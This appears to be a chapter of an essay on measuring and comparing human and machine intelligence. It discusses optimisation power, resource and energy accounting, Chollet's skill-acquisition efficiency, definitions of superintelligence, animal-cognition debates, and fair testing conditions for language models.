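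Smith gives such exceptions little weight. He grants that there is no indisputable measure of intelligence and that humans still do some cognitive things better, but he thinks AI may already be the most intelligent thing on Earth. A submarine doesn't paddle its fins, he writes, and it can go faster than any fish. His examples show how much the result depends on which abilities are compared. An aeroplane flies higher and faster than any bird, but it can't land on a twig. It's better at flying if flying means carrying something a long way quickly, which is what most people want from it. Smith expects the remaining human advantages to disappear. If they did, AI would be better at every cognitive task, and his claim would hold without any measure of intelligence.

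One could also relax the requirement. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to be superior on only "virtually all" tasks. This is reasonable for comparing one machine with people, but it doesn't always produce a ranking when there are more than two minds. Suppose three systems take three tests. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on the first test, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none ranks first. A higher threshold makes such cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out. With ten systems and ten tests arranged in the same way, each system beats the next on nine tests, and the last beats the first on nine.

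Limiting the weights avoids these circles. People who can't agree on exact weights may agree on a range, for instance that neither of two tasks counts for more than three times as much as the other. They can then accept any ranking that holds throughout the range. Agent A would still not rank above agent B, because it is ahead only when the first environment counts for more than 1.2 times as much as the second. But an agent that scored 0.9 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second would rank above B. Its lead of 0.5 in the first outweighs B's lead of 0.1 in the second, even when the second counts for three times as much. This method again requires the differences between scores to be meaningful, and the people who chose the range have to defend it.

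## Counting resources, prior knowledge and the number of minds

A ranking by results ignores the resources each mind used. A planet-sized machine that plays slightly better chess than a laptop would rank above it, but few people would conclude that the machine had a better design. To compare the designs, we have to account for the resources each mind used and what it knew at the start. We also have to decide how many people to compare a machine with.

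### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring a mind by how rarely chance would do as well. We take every outcome that could have happened and count those that are at least as good, by the mind's own preferences, as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

The answer is measured in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. Opening a lock with 10,000 combinations on the first try takes 13.3 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20. Yudkowsky's own example is a Toyota Corolla, which has about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car, so the Corolla's designers hit a tiny target even though better cars are possible.

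The calculation requires a preference order and a way to count outcomes, and both are hard to get. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's follow-up post, concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems. Preferences are especially difficult because we usually have to infer them from behaviour. If thirty coin flips produce a jumbled sequence, anyone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore accepts a claim about preferences only if it helps us predict what will happen next. Counting is hard because the arrangements of a car's atoms don't come in separate units, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each region of possibilities. The Legg–Hutter score similarly requires someone to decide how much weight to give each environment.

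Bits also measure how rare a result is, not how hard it was to find. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed this out in a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), another post in Yudkowsky's series. Suppose a program has to print ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a beginner could write the program in a few lines. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so composing one counts as fewer bits, although it is much harder.

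Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who sees the short solution, and that a searcher trying strings at random would find it harder than the song. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it means we can't tell which of two minds is cleverer by comparing their bits on different problems. Bits also don't measure how much a result is worth. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

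### Why evolution counts as stupid

If time and computation don't matter, the best method is often to try every possible solution. Yampolskiy (2011) noted that brute force is the easiest algorithm to discover and understand, and that it finds exact solutions to the hardest standard problems in computer science. But it is far too slow for large problems. A measure of problem-solving power alone would therefore rank a mindless search above a clever shortcut that occasionally missed the best answer.

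Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as efficient optimisation. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that managers counted lines of code as output when they should have counted them as expenses.

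On this view, evolution is powerful but stupid. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but it needed millions of species and billions of years. Yudkowsky claimed that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make things far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can test that claim, though engineers have made progress much faster than evolution does.

Evolution shouldn't get the credit for the engineers' work just because it produced them. The programmers who wrote Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves, and we don't rate their chess by its victory. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that the programmers did their work once, while Deep Blue had to search for good moves again in every game. Before dividing a result by the resources used to get it, we have to say which process we are measuring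 and over what period.

### A thousand runs of a small system

Dividing performance by resources gives strange results even when it is clear what resources each system used. Suppose a small system uses one unit of resources and reaches an outcome in the best 1 in 2²⁰ of all outcomes. A large system uses 1,000 units and reaches the best 1 in 2³⁰. The small system gets 20 bits per unit and the large one 0.03, so by this measure the small system is 667 times more intelligent.

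We can check this by giving both systems the same budget. With 1,000 units, we can run the small system 1,000 times and keep the best result. If each run lands at random within the best 1 in 2²⁰ of outcomes, the best of 1,000 will on average be about a thousandth of the way down from the top of that region. Since 1,000 is almost 2¹⁰, this is roughly the best 1 in 2³⁰ of all outcomes. The small system therefore also gets about 30 bits, so the comparison gives no evidence that either system is better designed, although dividing bits by resources would make the large one look worse.

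In general, *n* independent runs add log₂ *n* bits, so we can judge the large system by how many runs the small system would need to match it. If the large system had reached only 25 bits, its design would look worse, because the small system could match it in 32 runs. At 45 bits, matching it would take about 34 million runs, and the large system would clearly be making better use of its 1,000 units.

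Yudkowsky himself gave a similar example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives them equal scores, but he suspected that the second was better designed. The rule for repeated runs supports his suspicion, since a second run of the first mind would add only one bit, and reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion runs.

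The rule holds only if the runs are independent. A program that does the same thing each time gets 20 bits however often we run it, and if the 1,000 runs produce only 100 different results, they are worth about 26.6 bits. The small system must also be able to reach the very best outcomes at least occasionally, so the rule does not apply to tasks it can never do, such as a dog proving a theorem.

Someone must also be able to compare the results without using much of the budget. If judging each result takes as many resources as producing it, the budget covers only 500 runs and about 29 bits. Some tasks, such as an operation on a patient, allow no second attempt. On such tasks, a large system that gets it right the first time has an advantage, even if the small one would have succeeded within a thousand tries.

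Independent runs are also a poor way to search when each attempt could instead build on the last. By the rule, 10⁴⁴ independent attempts add only 146 bits, enough to fix 73 letters of DNA. Evolution has done far better because it keeps improvements and modifies them. Although it is inefficient compared with an engineer, it is very efficient compared with a process that starts from nothing each time.

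### Efficiency and power

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people can also bring about unlikely things they want. Dividing by resources was partly meant to answer this, but it can lower a system's score just because the system has more resources. The 1,000 runs of the small system get 0.03 bits per unit and a single run gets 20, though the system is the same. Similarly, a scientist whose budget grows a thousandfold will probably make fewer discoveries per dollar, though she is no less intelligent.

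We could count only the resources a task needs, so that a millionaire who can solve a problem for five dollars gets the same credit as anyone else who can solve it for that amount. But this doesn't help with problems that take a large budget to solve. Hanson instead proposed using a production function, which gives a system's output for every combination of inputs, so that we can compare two systems at the same budget.

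Which system scores higher may depend on the resources each is given. Suppose the small system scores 20 bits with one unit of resources and gains one bit each time its resources double, while a rival starts at 10 bits and gains four. The small system is ahead until both have about ten units. At 1,000 units, the rival has about 50 bits and the small system about 30. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the ability to use extra resources might itself be part of intelligence, and this ability certainly matters when comparing minds that differ a millionfold in size.

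It is also unclear which resources to count. If one mind uses more memory and another more processing, we need a way to convert between the two to say which used less overall. Economists would look at market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that whoever sets the prices still has to solve the same problem. He added that some inputs have no sensible unit, such as the thousand different memories he might draw on to write an essay.

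Yudkowsky admitted that his division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial order. One mind would then rank above another if it did better with the same resources, but minds that used different mixtures of resources might not be comparable. A partial order is more modest than a score and easier to defend.

People who have to deal with a system often have no reason to care how efficient it is. A general facing a larger army can lose even if his own soldiers fight better per head. Yudkowsky agreed that how much an AI could help or harm humanity depends on its power, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. But efficiency matters for predicting what a design would do on better hardware, or whether a rival could copy its success with few resources.

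Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Yudkowsky and Rogstad write in *Deep Blue* that modern chess programs play much better than Deep Blue with much less computing power, so they are ahead on both counts. The large system with 30 bits is ahead of a single small one only in power. Both claims can be true, and the phrase "more intelligent" doesn't specify which one the speaker is making.

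### Chollet's conditions

Besides having more resources, a system can do well because its makers gave it the answers or let it practise for longer than anyone could live. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a program.

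Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Each task contributes, roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the system could not get from its starting state and the simplest solution to its training examples. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that is in the system at the start. If the shortest program that does the task well enough is 1,000 bits long, and the system's starting state supplies 300 of them, its prior knowledge is 0.3. Experience counts only information relevant to the task and new to the learner. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same difficulty and both start with prior knowledge of 0.3, but the first needs 0.5 of experience and the second 0.2.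 Prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the second scores 1.6 times as high. The full measure averages these scores over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

No program can find the shortest solution to every task, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. For practical comparisons, Chollet requires that both systems be able to learn the same tasks, be tested against a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and start with similar prior knowledge. The more intelligent system is then the one that reaches the required skill with less experience on average.

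A human and a vastly larger system could probably meet the first two conditions, but only if the comparison were restricted. The shared tasks would have to be small enough for a person to learn, which excludes those on which the larger mind would have its greatest advantage. The required skill could be no higher than a human expert's, so anything the larger mind could do beyond that would not count. Its measured advantage in learning would also be limited. If a person can learn a task from three examples, a mind with the same prior knowledge that still needs an example can do no better than learn it from one. Chollet accepts this kind of restriction, and says that comparing the highest skill each system can reach is not a comparison of intelligence.

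Chollet's basic measure also ignores time and computation. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein would tie with the real one, because both need the same information to learn the same things. If the measure counted time, the faster Einstein would win by a factor of a thousand. A larger mind could spend the equivalent of centuries studying each example, and its score would reflect whatever it learned but not the effort. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that people may want to include.

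Similar prior knowledge is the hardest condition to meet, because a machine trained on most of what people have written can't set that knowledge aside for a test, and neither can a person set aside the knowledge that evolution supplied. Chollet recommends tests that rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from very early in life. Engineers might one day build a huge machine that has only this knowledge.

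If a mind's makers built in the solution to every task, it would have nothing left to learn and would score close to zero on Chollet's measure of intelligence. That is consistent with his definition, but the score would be of little use to someone who had to compete with this mind.

### Counting experience

Experience is fairly easy to count in games. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess. A person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000, so AlphaZero played about 600 times as many. But Chollet compares learners at a fixed level of skill, and AlphaZero ended up much stronger than any grandmaster. A fair count would therefore include only the games AlphaZero played before it reached the grandmaster's level. It would also include the games by other players that the grandmaster had studied, because AlphaZero's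 training used none of them.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who hears or reads 10 million words a year encounters 200 million by age twenty. The models were therefore trained on over 50,000 times as many words.

But people also learn by looking. Researchers who recorded signals from guinea pigs' retinas in 2006 estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over twenty years, at sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 525 terabytes from one eye. The model's fifteen trillion fragments, at about four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes. By this count, the person has had nearly nine times as much experience as the model.

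Chollet counts only relevant and new information, so neither total fits his definition. Most of what we see is much like what we saw a moment earlier, and blind children learn to speak without seeing anything. For learning language, the word count is therefore closer to the right measure, and the model does look like a much less efficient learner than a person. For learning to catch a ball or cross a room, the count clearly has to include what a person has seen.

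The amount of information a mind inherits is also a poor guide to how much trial and error it took to find that information. The human genome's 6 billion bits come to 0.75 gigabytes, 80,000 times less than the text. A newborn's inheritance is therefore tiny if we count bits, but enormous if we count the trial and error that produced it, because evolution took billions of years to select those bits. Chollet's measure counts an inheritance only by how much of the solution it contains.

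### Counting energy

In February 2026, AI's energy use led to a public argument about the same issue. At an event in New Delhi, Altman said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He was counting about twenty years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. Industry leaders and environmental campaigners criticised the comparison (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026, *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*).

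A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in twenty years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 310,000 MWh, enough to run about 88,000 brains for twenty years.

The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain because Epoch AI based it on what it knew about an earlier model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up the training. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the major laboratories still refuse to publish full figures for their energy use. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the training used as much energy as thousands of brains.

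What we include on the human side makes a bigger difference:

| What counts as the human cost | Energy over 20 years | Number of people equal to training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The brain alone, at 20 watts | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| The whole body, at 100 watts | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| An average American's share of national energy use | about 1,600 MWh | about 190 |

A brain can't learn without a body, so the first row is probably too narrow. The last row includes heating, transport and industry, most of which have little to do with education. If we count them, we should also count the energy needed to make the machine's chips and to support the engineers who trained it. The result is different again if we compare money instead of energy. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. By one widely quoted estimate, a middle-income American family spends about $310,000 raising a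 child to seventeen, so the same money would raise about 1,600 children.

We could go further back and count human culture, or evolution, toward each person's total. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and a modern student benefits from what some of them discovered. But a language model learns from their writing too, so it would be unfair to count culture only for the student. If we count it for both, the shared amount is so large that the two totals look almost equal, though they still differ by 310 gigawatt-hours.

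Whether to count the resources already used depends on what we want to know. We can ignore them when deciding whether to train another model or educate more students, because neither choice will change how much was used. But we have to include all of them when estimating what it takes to produce such minds from nothing.

The energy used in training can also be divided among a model's users. If 10 million people use a model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train, each person's share is 31 kilowatt-hours, about what a brain uses in 65 days. The energy used to train a doctor can likewise be divided among patients, who may number in the thousands. But a second doctor needs another long education, whereas copying a model takes only more hardware. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy includes everything the original has learned, and that copies can share what they learn afterwards.

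Once minds exist, we can compare how much energy they use. Epoch AI estimates that a typical question to ChatGPT uses about 0.3 watt-hours, though long documents and extended reasoning can take much more. A brain uses that much in 54 seconds, so ChatGPT uses less energy on a typical question than a person who needs several minutes to answer. The world's 8 billion brains together use about 160 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the power used by AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts in July 2026.

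None of these figures measures intelligence by itself. To say that one mind learned more efficiently than another, we need to compare the energy each used to reach the same skill, and Grok 4 and a twenty-year-old have very different skills. Altman was right that a person's education also uses energy. The energy used per user supports his argument if we care about how little energy it takes to give many people an answer, but the brain figure counts against it if we care about how much energy one mind needs to learn.

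### One person, a firm or everyone

The energy account compares 88,000 people with one model, which raises the question of who the machine is supposed to compete with. Commenters on *Optimization* asked how much of any achievement belongs to an individual. One wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but that on a desert island he could probably make only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. His optimisation power would differ between the two places even though his brain would be the same.

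Yudkowsky replied that this was partly why he spoke of optimisation processes rather than optimisers. Building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science as well as the people on the site. The commenter then asked whether building a car in 1950 took better optimisation than building a wagon in 1850, or only more of it. The question has no clear answer, because the car's designers could draw on another century of work by what Pothos and Widdows call communities of knowledge.

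If we compare a machine with one person, we have to say what tools the person may use. Without books or a pencil, even a physicist would do badly at physics. With a computer, the same physicist can do calculations that would otherwise take centuries. If the tools may include the machine itself, the comparison shows nothing, because the person can copy the machine's answers and will never lose except on time.

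A firm is often a better match for a very large system than a single person is. A model that runs as a million copies can answer customers, write software and check accounts at the same time, which no single employee could do, however clever. It would be misleading to say that the model outperforms a human because it gets through more work than one accountant. We could compare all the copies with a firm of the same size, or one copy with one accountant, and the results might differ.

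Adding people doesn't always help in proportion to their number. If 8 billion people each made one independent attempt at a problem and someone picked out the best, the rule for repeated runs would give them only about 33 bits more than one person. People can do worse than this, but they can also do much better when they divide up the work and build on one another's results, as scientists do.

In 1999, Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won after four months, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky mentions the match in *New report*, an outline of a longer study, where he argues that human groups are surprisingly inefficient at turning extra people into better solutions. One game is weak evidence, and a vote selects the most popular move, which may not be the best one suggested. But the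 match shows that a machine's strongest human opponent may be one person rather than a crowd.

### Tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues allow for this in their definition of superintelligence. They define a human collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. To qualify as superintelligent, a machine must outperform tens of thousands of such experts. The experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, while the machine has at most one year.

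They compare this group to a specialised field of research or a large corporation. If it has 20,000 members who each work 2,000 hours a year, the group works 40 million hours a year. The machine described at the start, which thinks a million times faster than a person, would do that much thinking in 40 hours, or less than two days. But the definition is based on results rather than hours, and extra hours alone would do little for a mediocre scientist like the one Davis imagined.

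By this yardstick, the machine has to beat a large group of people, whether it is one mind or a million cooperating copies. Typing faster than a clerk is not enough. The 2010 cut-off also prevents the human side from winning by first building a superintelligence of its own.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a machine superintelligent if a large group of people could add nothing to what it did alone. This definition avoids having to choose a year or a number of experts, but the standard rises as people get better at working with AI, perhaps to far above the level of the team. They also thought it would mislead people, because even if people could add nothing to a machine's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

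The team size and the date are stipulations, since nothing about intelligence itself makes 10,000 experts a better comparison than 1,000, or 2010 a better date than 1990. The choice can affect the result, because a machine might beat a team using the tools of 1990 and lose to the same team using those of 2010. Genewein and colleagues chose a demanding standard so that they would not have to draw exact distinctions between individuals and groups, which is sensible for their purpose. A reader can prefer another standard without being mistaken about machines.

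"Well-coordinated" is also an idealisation. Real groups of 20,000 people have rivalries, duplicate one another's work and lose time in meetings. No one will assemble such a team for every problem and keep it away from modern tools for ten years, so any claim that a machine has passed will rest on an estimate of what the team would have done. We can make that estimate with some confidence if the machine quickly solves a problem that a whole field has failed to solve for decades, but it's much harder if nobody has seriously tried the problem.

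The yardstick also sets no limit on the resources the machine may use. The brains of 20,000 experts would consume about 35 gigawatt-hours in ten years, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. A machine could pass by using a thousand times as much energy as those brains and more training data than all the experts could read. We would know that it was more powerful than the team, but not whether it had a better design or had simply used far more energy and data.

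## Testing humans and machines under comparable conditions

Even when we know what resources two minds have used, a test can mislead us because it suits one of them better. Psychologists had this problem with animals long before they tested machines. A pigeon may fail a task that a rat can do because the pigeon sees the apparatus differently, isn't hungry enough or has no paws, none of which has much to do with intelligence.

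### Goldfish, rats and pigeons

In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) proposed that all non-human vertebrate species are equally intelligent. Psychologists had reported many differences in how fish, reptiles, birds and mammals learn. Macphail thought that none of these clearly came from intellect, because they could equally have come from what he called contextual variables, such as the animals' senses, their motivation or the movements a task required. He therefore adopted the null hypothesis, which assumes no difference until evidence shows one. He made an exception for humans because he thought they have an inborn device for acquiring language in addition to the general intelligence they share with other vertebrates.

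One of his examples was about disappointment. In a 1942 experiment, rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16. They slowed down, and soon ran more slowly than rats that had never had more than 16. In 1967, goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms suddenly got only 4, and didn't slow down. M. E. Bitterman, one of the two psychologists who tested the goldfish, concluded that rats form expectations and fish do not. He thought a fish learns only to respond to a stimulus in a certain way and can't associate one stimulus with another.

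Bitterman later disproved this himself. He gave goldfish food for nosing a target that showed a line on a coloured background. One fish, for example, always saw either a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. It then saw the lines on a black background and had to learn which one brought food. Finally, it saw the colours without lines and had to learn which colour brought food. Fish learned the colour task faster if the rewarded colour had originally appeared with the rewarded line. They must therefore have associated the colours with the lines, although nothing in the original training required it.

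Goldfish rarely slow down when a reward gets worse, but rats don't always slow down either. When researchers switched rats from a strong sugar solution to a weak one, the rats ran no more slowly than rats that had always had the weak one.

A similar case involved pigeons in a maze with food at the end of several arms, where an efficient animal doesn't return to an arm it has already emptied. Researchers reported in 1981 that pigeons did worse than rats in such a maze, and attributed this to a poorer memory for places. Macphail suspected that the test was responsible. In 1985, other researchers made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

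### Why the hypothesis was hard to refute

A failed test couldn't refute Macphail's hypothesis by itself, because researchers can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry. Bitterman had proposed a remedy called systematic variation. If hunger might explain a species' failure, researchers should test it at many levels of hunger. If it fails at every level and another species succeeds across a wide range, hunger probably isn't the reason. Researchers can then vary the reward, the apparatus and other conditions in the same way.

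Macphail approved of this method but noted that few researchers had used it, because it takes so long. Testing five levels of hunger with four rewards in three mazes requires 60 versions of the experiment for each species, and a sceptic can always suggest another variable to test.

In one of the thirty commentaries published with his article, the psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that the evidence fitted either view. Researchers who found no difference could blame an insensitive test, and those who found a difference could blame the conditions.

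Roger Thomas complained that only repeated failures could overturn the hypothesis, and journals seldom publish failures. His way to deal with contextual variables was to give an animal easy and hard tasks with the same kinds of objects and rewards. If it does the easy ones, poor eyesight or a lack of appetite can't explain why it fails the hard ones. His own rats had attempted 300 problems, with five trials on each, in which they had to choose the odd one out. They learned to do better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, but never on the first. They seemed to be learning which object brought food without grasping the idea of oddness.

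Macphail replied that a contextual variable can affect a hard task without affecting an easy one. In one experiment, some pigeons chose between two lit keys and others between two lit food trays. Both groups learned about equally well which colour brought food. But when the experimenters repeatedly switched the rewarded colour, the pigeons with the keys made many more errors.

Edmund Fantino thought the hypothesis was almost impossible to refute in principle, and suggested extending it to humans. Macphail answered that he had not simply appealed to unknown variables, because later experiments had usually eliminated the reported differences. He did not think experiments could eliminate the gap between humans and other animals, and asked which contextual variables anyone would change to teach a dolphin differential calculus.

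His reply is relevant to much larger minds. People accept a gap as wide as the one between us and dolphins without insisting on systematic variation first. Fair conditions matter most when two minds are closer in ability, or when each is better at different things.

Researchers still disagree about whether intelligence differs among nonhuman species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts that there are no differences of kind among nonhuman vertebrates, but argues that species differ in how much testers must allow for contextual variables. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues from studies of birds that intelligence does vary across species.

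### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) urged people who compare humans with machines to use a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Performance is what a system does on a particular test. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability, which the system might show under better conditions. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface.

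Better conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees lack more than the right vocal tract.

Firestone recommended giving machines human limits where possible, and he based his advice mainly on experiments with programs that label pictures. Changes too small for us to see can make such a program label a cat as a dog. This may not mean that the program processes pictures very differently from us, because our eyes blur fine detail before the brain receives it. Elsayed and colleagues added a model of the retina to several programs and looked for changes that would still fool the programs. The altered pictures of cats then looked like dogs to people too, at least in brief glimpses.

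Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some programs confidently label a pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe it that way, but they can use any words they like, while the program has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on the list, their answers agreed with the program's more often than expected by chance.

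An identical test can be unfair. Rewarding both people and rats with dollars, for example, would motivate only the people. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but they suddenly fail when the piece shrinks below a critical size. Programs got worse gradually as the same pieces shrank, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that programs recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a program, the program also failed suddenly.

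Some differences between people and machines remain even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million. Firestone could find no superficial explanation, since the shapes were easy to see and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Networks with a different design may do much better.

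### Preparing both sides

In the sentence "The dogs that the farmer near the gates feeds are hungry", a reader has to match "feeds" to the farmer and "are" to the dogs, despite the other nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models on difficult sentences like this, and the people did better. But Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences.

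Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023, this time giving the models a few examples before each test sentence, which was still much less help than the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

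The original result therefore depended at least partly on who had practised. Lampinen's comparison is only roughly fair, because nobody knows how many examples in a prompt equal a person's training session. But it is fairer than one in which only the people know what the task is.

The form of a question can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024) asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. They also measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. The probabilities often identified the better sentence more accurately than the answers did. A model, like many people, can therefore follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

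Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of ability. They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the dismissal of a machine's success because its method differs from ours. They think a network can add if it has learned a general method, however strange, but not if it has only memorised a list of sums.

Exaggerated ideas about human ability can also bias a comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that researchers examine machines' results sceptically but rarely examine the human results they compare them with in the same way. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of critics who expect nearly perfect grammar from a model but ignore people's mistakes when judging what people know.

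### How many allowances to make

People can also judge machines too generously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both human-centred bias and anthropomorphism, which is seeing human-like tendencies in a machine too readily. If a machine fails, someone can always claim that it would have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another tool. Macphail's critics made much the same complaint about contextual variables.

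One dispute concerns puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models did at least as well as the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did badly unless they could run a program.

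Millière and Rathkopf treat a difficulty as separate from the ability under test if it worsens performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. This criterion works well for grammar, because speaking correctly doesn't require judging sentences. It is harder to apply to the shuffled alphabet. Counting is a different skill from seeing an analogy, but reasoning by analogy arguably consists of applying a familiar relation to unfamiliar material. So the two sides could agree about every result and still disagree about whether the models can reason by analogy.

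Time to think raises a similar problem. Many models fail when they have to answer at once but succeed when they can write out their reasoning, so Millière and Rathkopf argue that a wrong immediate answer is weak evidence of inability. They define competence as what a system could do under ideal conditions, but those conditions have to include some limit on time and paper. Otherwise, by the universality argument, every person and every general-purpose computer is competent at every computable task, and competence is useless for comparing a person with a much larger mind.

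Testers can avoid some of these problems by deciding, before they see any results, what help to allow, and by offering similar help to humans and machines. Otherwise, they may mistake luck for hidden ability. On a test of ten questions with four possible answers each, a system that only guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting six or more right. If someone tries a hundred prompts and the guesses are independent each time, the chance that at least one prompt produces such a score is about 86 per cent.

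Researchers can also report how much help the humans and machines needed. The suggestion about animals in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* could apply to machines. A system that succeeds with almost any clear instructions is more capable in one useful sense than a system that succeeds with only one prompt in a hundred, even if their best scores are the same.

### A scale based on the world's population

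Fair conditions are of limited use if the people who take the test are unusual. Researchers often compare AI systems with the people who are easiest to recruit, such as students or online workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose comparing them with everyone in the world. Their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, several kinds of knowledge, and features of the task such as how long it takes.

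On each scale, a question's level is supposed to depend on the share of the world's population, *p*, that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_*B* *p*

If the base, *B*, is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1. A question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. A machine that can answer level 3 questions in reasoning but only level 1 questions in social understanding would match one person in a thousand at reasoning and one in ten at social understanding.

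Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore took questions from existing tests, including international school assessments, and used language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. In one question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from a formula and the length of his stride. Of the 15-year-olds who tried it, 19 per cent got it right. The language model is given the question, this figure and a description of the pupils, and estimates the worldwide success rate, taking into account age, education, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

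To check the method, the researchers gave language models the success rate of one group of test-takers, such as women or people from one country. They then asked the models to estimate the rate among all test-takers, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests, the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was above 0.92.

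The method worked much less well on TIMSS, an international assessment of school mathematics and science. The average error was 12 to 16 percentage points, and the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Before any adjustment by a language model, the success rates of the separate groups correlated with the overall rates at about 0.83, so by this measure the models' adjustments made the estimates worse.

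Estimating the whole world's success rate is even harder, and nobody can check the result. In the original ICAR sample of nearly 97,000 people, about three-quarters lived in the United States and most were students. Romero and colleagues report that errors increased with cultural distance, and acknowledge that language models have Western biases. They hope that better models will reduce the errors. Until someone tests more of the world's population, the scale partly measures what a language model has learned to predict about people.

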